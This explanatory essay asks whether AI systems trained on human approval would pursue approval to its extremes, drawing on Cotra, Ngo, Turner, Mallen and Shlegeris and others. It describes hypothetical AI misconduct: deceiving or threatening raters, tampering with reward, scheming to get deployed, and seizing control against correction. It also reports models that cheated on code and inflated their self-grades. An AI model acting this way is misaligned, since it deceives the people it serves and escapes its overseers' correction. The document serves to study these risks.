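# Whether AI Systems Trained on Approval Would Pursue Approval to Its Extremes

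## How approval training works and what the disaster argument assumes

Modern AI assistants learn part of their behaviour from human approval. People compare a model's answers, and a training program turns the comparisons into scores and adjusts the model to raise them. In some arguments for AI catastrophe, a system trained this way to please people becomes very powerful and then secures approval without limit, by force or fakery. Whether this would happen depends on what goals such training gives a system and how far the system would go to achieve them.

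In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on tasks ranging from mathematical puzzles to business advice, and rewards it largely on human judgement. By the end of training, Alex can do scientific research and understands how its own training works, including the psychology of the people who score it. Magma then releases many copies, which advance technology so fast that people lose track of what the copies are doing. Cotra argues that taking control would then earn Alex more reward than pleasing people. It could threaten people into giving higher scores, change records so that results look good, or edit the reward directly and stop anyone from changing it back.

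Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not, but only under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this style of training scales far enough to automate research, and safety work goes no further than basic and obvious precautions. Cotra makes the assumptions about racing and weak precautions to isolate the problem, without claiming they are true.

### The training loop

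A language model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but nothing in pretraining directs it to be useful to the person typing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make its model GPT-3 useful in this way, and called the result InstructGPT. The same method had earlier been used to train simulated robots and players of Atari games.

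OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers. They wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. For each of some 33,000 further prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that researchers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they assign numerical scores.

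Human judgement is too slow and expensive to score every answer that a model produces in training, so the researchers trained a second network to predict it. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers fixes the predicted chance that a labeler would prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

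If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. Because only differences between scores matter, the scale has no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted it to make the labelers' own example answers average zero.

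The last stage changes the assistant itself. Researchers refer to the trained system as a policy, meaning a rule that turns situations into actions. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with high scores become more probable and answers with low scores less so. In its simplest form, known as the policy gradient, the average adjustment is

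$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and π the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to that answer. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely, and the score sets how far to move along it. Suppose the policy writes two summaries of the same report, and the reward model gives one of them 2 and the other −1. After the update the first summary is slightly more probable than before and the second slightly less. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, using a more stable relative of the same algorithm. The score goes into the calculation that changes the parameters. It is not part of the text that the policy reads while it writes.

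A reward model is a rough stand-in for people. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. If a policy climbs such a score for long enough, it can reach text that the reward model rates highly and people do not. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score for drifting away from the model that had learned from the examples:

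$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer that is now ten times as likely as it was under the starting policy loses about 2.3β points, where β is a constant the researchers choose. They could also gather new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters to that GPT-3 model. Labelers who had contributed no training data agreed. The labelers were contractors judging answers to prompts written mostly by other people, so they had to guess what those people meant. Their written instructions prioritized helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues state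 that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

An approval signal is any score used in training that records how much a person liked an output, or a model's estimate of how much people would like it. A grader is the person or model that assigns the score.

### Graders other than people

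The leading systems in 2026 learn from several kinds of grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by further training, with crowd workers who choose between outputs. It also describes reinforcement learning in simulated work settings, where the model writes software, solves mathematical problems or operates a desktop computer. The grader in these settings may be another language model or a fixed rule, such as a hidden test that a program must pass. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the successor models of November 2026 came with essentially the same account of their training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to think at length before answering through reinforcement learning, and it lists changes to the grading among the improvements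 that made Astra better behaved.

When a language model judges an answer in place of a person, its score is still an approval signal. A software test result is not, because it measures whether the program runs correctly, regardless of anyone's opinion. Present-day assistants are therefore trained on a mixture of signals, including approval. Cotra's scenario already allows for this. Alex's rewards come from human judgement, game scores and other models, which Cotra compares to a job where the boss's opinion decides but the boss relies heavily on sales figures.

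### The argument in four premises

The disaster argument depends on the idea of an extreme, which is the option that scores highest on a goal when every option is open, including options that never came up in training. For example, a restaurant owner who wants a high average rating on a review site can ordinarily raise it with better food, shorter waits and friendlier staff. If every option were open, the owner could also write thousands of false reviews, threaten critics, or take over the site and fix the rating at five stars. Fixing the rating is the extreme of the goal "a high rating", and it requires no diners. The extreme of the goal "diners who enjoy their meals" would be quite different, although an owner with either goal would do much the same things on an ordinary day.

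Reduced to its steps, the disaster argument runs as follows.

1. Training favours behaviour that graders score highly.
2. The system therefore comes to want the approval signal.
3. It pursues what it wants to the maximum, over long periods and by any means.
4. That maximum is terrible for people.

Premise 1 is the loop described above, plus the claim that graders make mistakes and training rewards the behavior they wrongly approve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), which restates the case for catastrophe in modern machine learning terms, gives a standard example. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like grasping, so the human supervisors rewarded it. Cotra expects subtler versions from a more capable system, which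 could tell evaluators what they want to hear or convince them that its work was better than it was.

Getting from there to premise 2 requires a claim about what forms inside the system. "Want" need not imply feelings. Under Ngo and colleagues' working definition, a policy has a goal if it internally represents possible outcomes and which plans would lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes. They expect training to instil goals that consistently correlate with reward. If supervisors often reward answers because of false beliefs, being as convincing as possible correlates with reward better than telling the truth does. So does making the recorded reward as large as possible, a goal that applies to every task. Cotra reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a system like Alex, which knows how its scores are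 produced and that training pushes towards higher scores, will learn to act on that knowledge.

Premise 3 concerns scale. Alex's training counts rewards only up to the end of the current episode, but the takeover in Cotra's story keeps them high indefinitely. The system's goal therefore has to extend well beyond anything it met in training. Ngo and colleagues think that goals do tend to broaden like this. They note that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French, although more than 96% of the data it learned from was in English. They also compare AI systems to people, who evolved and grow up seeking the approval of those around them. Given the chance, many people seek it from far larger numbers, across the world or across generations, and by means their ancestors never had, such as social media. Developers may also encourage broader goals on purpose, since a system that plans creatively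 towards distant, open-ended goals is more valuable to them.

The case for premise 4 starts from the fact that a system's reward is insecure as long as people can correct the system, lower its scores or switch it off. Cotra concludes that the best strategy would include defending against anyone who tried to regain control, if necessary by eliminating them. Ngo and colleagues argue more generally that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, and that with many kinds of power, such as military power, one party's gain is another's loss.

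Critics have focused on the two middle steps. The researcher Alex Turner disputes premise 2, arguing that reward shapes how a system thinks without becoming the system's goal. Critics of premise 3 argue that a system could want approval, or want people to be satisfied, without pursuing that goal to its extreme.

A defender can give up premise 2 and still keep the conclusion. Cotra argues that even if Alex has motives other than reward, seizing control still gives it freedom, security and resources to pursue them. Ngo and colleagues explain how such a system could have scored well throughout training. A policy with an unrelated long-term goal and enough understanding of its situation would try to please its graders because high scores make people more willing to trust and deploy it, and make further training less likely to alter its goal. Once it could achieve that goal without their approval,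 it would have no further reason to seek approval. In this version of the argument, the system doesn't force people to approve of it, but they still lose control. Premises 3 and 4 must then hold for whatever goal the system acquired, and high scores in training do not establish what that goal is.

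## Six goals that would earn the same approval in training

A system that earns high scores in training might want any of at least six things. Suppose a company trains an assistant on requests such as "write a program that adds up my shop's invoices", and a human rater reads each result and scores it. The assistant could come to want:

- the recorded number, meaning the score that the training computer stores and uses to adjust the assistant
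- the grader's favourable verdict, meaning that whoever or whatever judges the work judges it to be good
- visible signs of pleasure, such as smiles, thanks and praise
- people's actual satisfaction, in the ordinary sense of the word
- a bundle of habits and task goals, such as making programs run, answering politely and closing every bracket
- something unrelated, such as a world with as many paperclips as possible, which the assistant expects to bring about more easily if it looks good now.

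A goal is terminal if an agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it as a means to something else. Approval is only instrumental for the assistant that wants paperclips. The assistant that wants the recorded number has that number as its terminal goal, and pleases the rater as a means to it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines instrumental goals causally. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. This definition assumes that the agent is after reward, which critics of the disaster argument dispute.

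### Why training does not tell them apart

In ordinary training, where the rater knows the subject and the assistant can only write text, the assistant's best response to the invoice request is a working program with a clear explanation. If it wants a high recorded number, a working program gets the highest one. If it wants a good verdict or thanks, a working program is the most likely way to get either. If it wants people to be satisfied, it needs to give the shop owner a program that produces correct totals. An assistant with the right habits writes the program without further thought. An assistant that wants paperclips writes it too, because a poor score might lead the company to retrain or discard it before it could make any.

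The score in the policy gradient depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on the reason for the answer. The gradient also depends on the network's inner workings, so training would change two systems with different motives in different ways. But neither system would score lower because of its motive, so training would not push against either motive.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the same point with an agent that gets reward only when it reaches a certain goal. If the goal is the only red object around, selecting agents for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He concludes that selection gives no special advantage to agents that want reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from the same ambiguity but worry about it much more.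 If people send a large reward to show that something pleased them, and the agent must work out what, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation could refute that conclusion.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) maps the possible motives on a causal diagram. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a reward model's score. Reward strengthens the patterns of thought that led to it, and those patterns then influence what the system does once it is in use. Training can favor a motive that aims at reward, at a mixture of things that cause reward (such as passing tests), or at something the system could achieve only if it were put into use. The paperclip goal belongs to the last group, which the paper calls schemers.

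Whether agents with different goals behave the same way can depend on what they are able to do. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an agent that wants a high number in the log files, which are a copy that the training update does not use. If the agent's best method is to pass the tests, it behaves just like an agent that wants reward. If it learns to edit the log, its training reward does not rise, so training does not reinforce the editing.

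The goals also stop earning equal approval when graders make mistakes. The claw that only seemed to grasp the ball earned approval that an honest policy might have missed. In the coding example, an agent that passes only the correct tests scores lower than one that also passes the erroneous ones. In such cases, an AI that wants people to be satisfied is at a slight disadvantage to one that wants the number, the verdict or the paperclips. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without some kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores, because the models never tried them and so training never reinforced them. They therefore do not infer that the disadvantaged motives disappear.

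### Four offers

Hypothetical choices can distinguish between goals that would earn the same approval in ordinary training. In each choice below, the assistant believes the offer and can carry out either option.

The first is a button that records the top score even though the assistant has done no work and nobody has judged anything. The alternative is to write the program. The rater would like it and say so, but a fault would keep any score from being recorded.

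In the case of the deceived rater, the assistant can submit a program with a hidden error. The rater misses the error, praises the program and gives it full marks. A week later, the shop's accounts are wrong. The assistant could instead submit a sound program, which the rater would find dull and mark down.

In the drugged user case, the assistant can give a shop owner a drug that would make the owner praise anything, but nobody would score that praise. Alternatively, it can do useful work for the sober owner, who would nod, and a rater would give an ordinary mark.

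Finally, the assistant can write either a program that suits the owner perfectly for years but earns no rating or thanks, or a mediocre one that earns a good rating and thanks right away but that the owner will come to regret.

| What the system wants | Button, no task done | Deceived rater | Drugged user | Satisfied user, no rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded number | Takes | Takes | Refuses | Refuses |
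| Favourable verdict | Refuses | Takes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Signs of pleasure | Refuses | Takes | Takes | Refuses |
| Actual satisfaction | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Takes |
| Habits and task goals | Usually refuses | Depends on the habits | Usually refuses | Usually takes |
| Unrelated goal | Takes if it can stay secret | Takes if it can stay secret | Refuses | Refuses |

The answers for actual satisfaction depend on the error in the second offer coming to light. If nobody ever suffered from it, a system that cared only about how pleased people felt might accept the offer, while one that cared about whether people got what they wanted would still refuse.

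An AI with a bundle of habits is harder to predict because each habit applies only in certain situations. An assistant that has learned to sound confident may deceive a rater without aiming to. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model Anthropic researchers studied that behaved well in conversation but cheated when it wrote code.

Developers could make some of these offers for real. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In theory, a system that wants only its current reward accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A system with a long-term goal would be inclined to refuse, to protect its chance of being put to use. So would a system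 that simply wants to stay in use, a motive that Redwood Research groups with reward-seeking as "fitness-seeking". A refusal therefore doesn't show that a system wants people to be satisfied. Acceptance is more informative, but even a system that wants reward may refuse if it suspects that the developers will interrupt it.

### What each goal looks like at its extreme

At the extreme, an AI that wants the recorded number would fix it at its highest value and keep it there. This is called wireheading, which means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. The word comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s, in which researchers placed an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats became so attached to pressing the button that activated the electrode that they forgot to eat and sleep.

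Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that wireheading earns the most reward in a simple case. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, tampering is always possible and always brings 1, and honest work brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Write Q for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and chooses as profitably as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Then

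$$Q(\text{tamper}) - Q(\text{work}) \geq 1 - r > 0$$

An agent that always tampers gets the maximum reward at every step. An honest step earns at most r, and the agent can't make up the difference later because no step can earn more than the maximum. If the maximum is 1 and r is 0.8, each honest step earns at least 0.2 less than tampering would. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward when tampering is available. It does not show that training would produce that behaviour, or that a trained system would aim for it.

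This extreme requires no people, living or simulated. In an article that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter imagine a box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and an agent that reads the number through a camera. If the agent cares about the number the camera records, it could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera. It could then always use more energy to protect the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people who interfere. They argue that a sufficiently powerful agent of this kind would leave people no energy to live on.

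If the goal is a favourable verdict, the extreme depends on what the system counts as a grader. If the grader is a reward model, the extreme is whatever input produces the highest output, which may be text that no person would like. Reaching it would take a computer and no people. If the grader must be human, the system needs a living rater, but one might be enough, and the system could deceive or threaten that person or choose someone easy to impress. A simulated rater would do if the system counts it as a grader. Redwood Research describes a variant in which the system wants everything to look good to its developers and wants them never to notice anything they would fix. If there were no developers, nobody could notice a problem, but nothing could look good to them either.

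Visible signs of pleasure are easier to manufacture. If the system counts any image of a smile, at the extreme it would produce an enormous number of simulated or recorded smiles, and no people would need to exist to feel pleased. If it counts only smiles on real faces, it would need living people, but it could make them smile with drugs or threats.

Actual satisfaction, by contrast, requires someone to be satisfied. The extreme of this goal is a world with as much satisfaction as possible, which would require living people, or simulated people if simulations can have experiences. Neither a camera pointed at a piece of paper nor a crowd smiling out of fear would add any satisfaction. The goal alone doesn't determine which people would exist or what they would be satisfied with.

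A bundle of habits has no single extreme. An assistant that already closes every bracket cannot take that habit any further. Making a particular program run requires only a working computer, while politeness requires someone to be polite to. Bundles can still be dangerous if they contain an open-ended goal, and Mallen and Shlegeris think some would motivate a takeover once the opportunity arose. Other bundles would lead to much the same behaviour after training as during it.

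A system that pursued an unrelated goal to its extreme would produce as much as possible of whatever it had wanted all along. If it wanted paperclips, the resulting world could contain no people at all. If it wanted Latin speakers, it would need people, or simulated people if it counted them, but not their approval.

### Reward optimizers and reward-seekers

Researchers who ask whether a system "wants reward" use at least two definitions, and a system can meet one without meeting the other.

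Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably makes choices like "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward". His example is a choice between getting the reward of eating pizza without eating any and eating pizza without getting the reward. The button offer above has the same form. The definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so a reward optimizer need not explicitly represent reward or search for it.

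*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model forms a representation of its grader and "conditions its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards". The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor that watches the system in use. The degree of reward-seeking can vary with the situation. For example, a model might rely on simple habits in conversation but think hard about its grader when writing code. Reward-seeking can also be terminal, as in a system that wants approval for its own sake, or instrumental, as in one that wants to avoid correction so that it can make paperclips later. Both systems would be reward-seeking while someone is watching them.

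To illustrate the definition, suppose a system believes that its grader prefers double quotation marks in code and its users prefer single ones. Researchers then reverse both beliefs. If the system uses the marks it thinks the grader prefers each time, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Both beliefs have to change because a system that only wanted to please users might treat the grader's preference as evidence of theirs. Højmark and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in partly trained versions of an OpenAI model.

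A very simple agent that presses any reward button it sees, without knowing what the button is for, could be a reward optimizer, but it would not be reward-seeking because it has no beliefs about a grader. In a language model, the reverse is more likely. An assistant might use whichever quotation marks its grader prefers and still refuse to press the button, because it wants a favourable verdict on real work. The assistant that wants paperclips would also follow the grader's taste, but would leave the button alone if it might lose the company's trust by pressing it. Evidence that a system is reward-seeking therefore does not show whether it is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

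### Why specification gaming shows neither

Specification gaming means scoring well through an unintended solution to the task, without touching the scoring process. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled to hit targets for points and never finished the race. A coding assistant games its tests if it works out which answers they expect and writes a program that prints those answers. It would be wireheading if it altered the score itself. The looser term "reward hacking" often covers both. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define the term without mentioning motives, as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward.

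All six goals could lead an assistant to print the expected answers. Passing the tests raises the recorded number, earns a favourable verdict from an automatic grader and may bring thanks from a user who sees only that the tests have passed. Printing the answers also fits a habit of making tests pass, and it helps an assistant with an unrelated goal keep earning approval. Even an assistant that wants people to be satisfied might do it. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that when training penalizes such an assistant for not printing the expected answer, it may come to believe, falsely, that the developers wanted it to. It would then presumably stop if they convinced it otherwise.

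An assistant that prints the answers may not meet Turner's definition, which requires choosing reward over the task. It has chosen reward over the task its developers intended, but it may see passing the tests as the task. An assistant with that goal would refuse a button that raised the score while the tests still failed. Gaming also doesn't establish reward-seeking, since the CoastRunners agent could have learned to circle simply because circling had brought points, without representing a grader.

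Even wireheading can arise without a desire for reward. Africa and Ting trained two small language models to do simple tasks and then grade their own work. In one version of the experiment, a model's grade was its reward. In another, an outside measure of quality set the reward and the grade had no effect. When its own grades set the reward, one model's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. With outside scoring and no self-grading, quality reached about 0.20. The models also overrated their summaries when the grades had no effect on reward, though by less. The two self-grading versions used the same prompt, so the difference between them came from training. When grades set the reward and a model happened to give itself a high one, the update made high grades more likely. A habit of giving high grades would explain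 the result, and that habit would not lead the model to press a button it had never seen.

The motive behind specification gaming matters most when a system gains new options. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), contrasts two systems that cheat equally often in training. If a general desire for reward drives the cheating, a more powerful version would have reason to get reward in creative new ways as they became available. If the cheating comes from a set of narrow motives tuned to the training tasks, the system is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

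## The argument that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that a training program uses reward to change a system, and that the resulting system may care about something else. Textbooks encourage the belief that a trained agent tries to get reward. One that Turner quotes describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which he argues confuses the training program with the system it trains. Turner held this belief himself when he wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, but he now thinks it was wrong.

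Turner predicts that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that a reward is an instruction to adjust the network, though developers often read it as a statement of how good an outcome is. On his view, a reward for putting rubbish away doesn't measure how good it is that the rubbish has gone. This second claim could be true even if some systems did come to want reward.

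### What a reward strengthens

Turner starts with someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thought that seeing friends will be fun or the routine of lifting a slice to the mouth when hungry. None of these is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the bite would have strengthened that thought too, and over many meals they might have come to eat for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this can happen, but he thinks the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be acting on thoughts about reward, and that reward does not automatically create such thoughts.

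Turner then imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is dealing with rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens routines for handling them. Later the robot learns that button presses change it. If it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but Turner sees no reason why the robot would want that, since its training hasn't strengthened any concern with being updated. He replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting something enjoyable.

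One objection is that the robot might put rubbish away because it expects a reward from the start, and training would then strengthen that motive. Turner answers that a robot in a blue room could also put rubbish away because it expects to see a blue wall, and nobody worries about that. His answer is reasonable for a network that starts with random parameters but, as he later acknowledged, weaker for a language model pretrained on text about rewards and graders.

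### One update worked through

The policy gradient is easiest to follow when the system chooses from a short, fixed list of actions. McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), a set of lecture slides, derives the update for this case. The system keeps a preference score H(a), also called a logit, for each action a. The scores determine the probability π(a) of choosing each action:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{H(a)}}{\sum_b e^{H(b)}}$$

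The sum runs over all the available actions b, so that the probabilities add up to 1. After the system has taken an action A and received a reward R, the training program changes every preference score:

$$H_{\text{new}}(a) = H(a) + \alpha\,(R - \bar{R})\,(\mathbf{1}[a = A] - \pi(a))$$

Here α is the step size, which sets how far one experience can move the scores. R̄ is the baseline, usually the average reward so far. The term **1**[a = A] equals 1 for the action the system took and 0 for all others. A reward above the baseline therefore raises the score of the action taken and lowers the others, while a reward below the baseline does the opposite.

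Suppose an assistant talking to an upset user can tell a joke, listen, or take control of its reward by breaking into the computer that records it. The probability of joking is 0.60 and the probability of listening is 0.399. The assistant listens, and the user gives it a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1, the score for listening changes by 0.5 × (1 − 0.399), or about +0.30, and the score for joking changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.60), or −0.30.

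| Action | Probability before | Change in preference score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a joke | 0.600 | −0.30 | 0.452 |
| Listen | 0.399 | +0.30 | 0.547 |
| Seize the score | 0.001 | −0.0005 | 0.001 |

Training reinforces only actions the system has tried. Seizing control of the score might have brought a reward of 10, but the assistant did not do it, so that reward does not affect the update.

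At a steady probability of 0.1%, the assistant would have tried to seize the score about 31 times over the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used. If it had succeeded once and recorded a reward of 10, the same formula would have raised the probability of its doing so again from 0.1% to more than 99.9%. Turner advises keeping the button away from a system until the system can foresee what pressing it would do. This is fairly easy if the system only writes answers for a reward model to score, but harder if it learns by operating a computer.

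A real language model also differs from this example because it does not keep a separate score for each possible answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, the fragments of text the model writes one at a time. The same parameters produce all these probabilities, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of answers the model has never written. In a comment on Turner's essay, Oliver Sourbut notes that training can indirectly reinforce an untried action this way. An assistant rewarded for many small tricks might become more likely to try a large one.

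Turner has also corrected the essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general. The gradient changes whichever parameters would make the action more likely, and these need not be the ones that produced it. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

### Theorems that assume the system tries everything

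Some reinforcement learning algorithms come with a proof that they will eventually find the policy with the most reward. These proofs seem to contradict Turner. He discusses value iteration, which keeps a table of how much future reward each state of the world offers and repeatedly recalculates each entry from the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

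V(s) is the value of state s, r(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in that state, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world brings a reward of 1,000 and is 100 steps away. If γ is 0.99, that reward is worth about 366 now. The best policy is to head for the drug immediately unless something else is worth more.

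Turner points out that people can learn from reward without that compulsion. The proofs assume the calculation covers every state and action. To meet that assumption, a system that learned from experience would have to try everything, including things that would destroy it. A sensible system won't do that, and it may never try wireheading either, in which case the proofs do not apply.

The writer Gwern Branwen has pointed out that planning weakens this argument. A system with a good model of the world can predict the reward from an action it has never tried, just as people can know that a drug would feel good without taking it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues in his comments on Turner's essay that even a system that never explores wireheading will meet many ordinary cases in which reward does not match success at the task. He therefore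 doubts that limited exploration would make a system want the task instead of the reward, unless the two matched perfectly in practice.

### Selection and the coin at the end of the level

The simplest argument that training produces reward optimizers is that training selects for reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as in his example of the red object.

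*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of this from a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Rewarding it for reaching coins had taught it to go right. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

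The researchers also tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall by building levels with an end wall it could pass through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times and went through it every time. The training method, PPO, uses a second network, called the critic, to predict future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Although it was trained to predict reward, the critic had learned to track the end of the level, which merely accompanied reward.

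In another experiment, researchers rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent pursued keys as a goal in themselves. It went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The study suggests that the small difference may come only from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

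More varied training largely corrects the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that performance improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

The CoinRun result supports Turner's claim that reward can instil a goal other than reward. It is weaker evidence about systems that understand their own training, because the CoinRun agent was too simple to have a concept of reward. The remedy of placing coins randomly worked because going right then earned less than getting the coin. This is a problem for Turner, because graders' mistakes could likewise cause a system that wants people to be satisfied to earn less than one that seeks approval.

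Christiano's objection to the selection argument relies on cases like these. He expects a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world to score better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will gradually favour the first approach. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Turner's essay, thinks the task could plausibly become the system's goal if reward matched the task almost perfectly except when the system seized control of the score. He finds this less plausible if reward and the task always differ slightly, as they do with human feedback, because the system can nearly always score slightly better by working out what the rater will reward.

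Steven Byrnes, a researcher who compares AI systems with the brain, answered that a slight advantage in reward might not decide the outcome, because training's other biases, such as one towards simpler solutions, could favour a goal that brings slightly less reward. Turner concedes that broad training may help reward optimizers. If a system is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks can strengthen a desire for reward, but only the mazes strengthen a habit suited to mazes. However, broad training also strengthens any other motive that leads the system to do all the tasks well. Experimental evidence gives Turner's critics some support, since Højmark and colleagues found that their model's tendency to side with its grader generally rose during reinforcement learning.

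### Evolution and human motives

Turner next gives a counterexample to the idea that selecting for something produces an agent that wants it. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on genes directly or through relatives, but it did not produce people who try to maximize that fitness. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. They suggest that such substitutes are often easier to learn than the original goal and bring more frequent feedback.

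The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something does not always produce a desire for it, but it is weaker as a forecast for AI. Our ancestors had no concept of genes, so natural selection could not strengthen a desire to spread them. A language model may have a clear concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, and the comparison does not show how often training such a model would fail to make it want reward.

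The motives people acquire during their lives are also ambiguous evidence. Turner believes many people value reward weakly and some value it strongly, and he calls this the best remaining evidence that an AI might value reward for its own sake. He guesses in a footnote that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This resembles the choice he uses to define a reward optimizer, although he says pleasure and the brain's learning signal are probably different. Christiano doubts that human motives are much evidence either way, because he thinks human brains do a great deal besides learning from reward.

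### Why a system might leave the button alone

If the rubbish-collecting robot were intelligent enough, it could foresee that pressing its own button would make it care about the button and neglect rubbish. Because it currently cares about collecting rubbish, it would have a reason not to press the button. Turner thinks most other goals would give a system a similar reason. He gives the same explanation for why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who cares about dogs does not want to become a person who would neglect them for pleasure, though addiction shows that this protection can fail.

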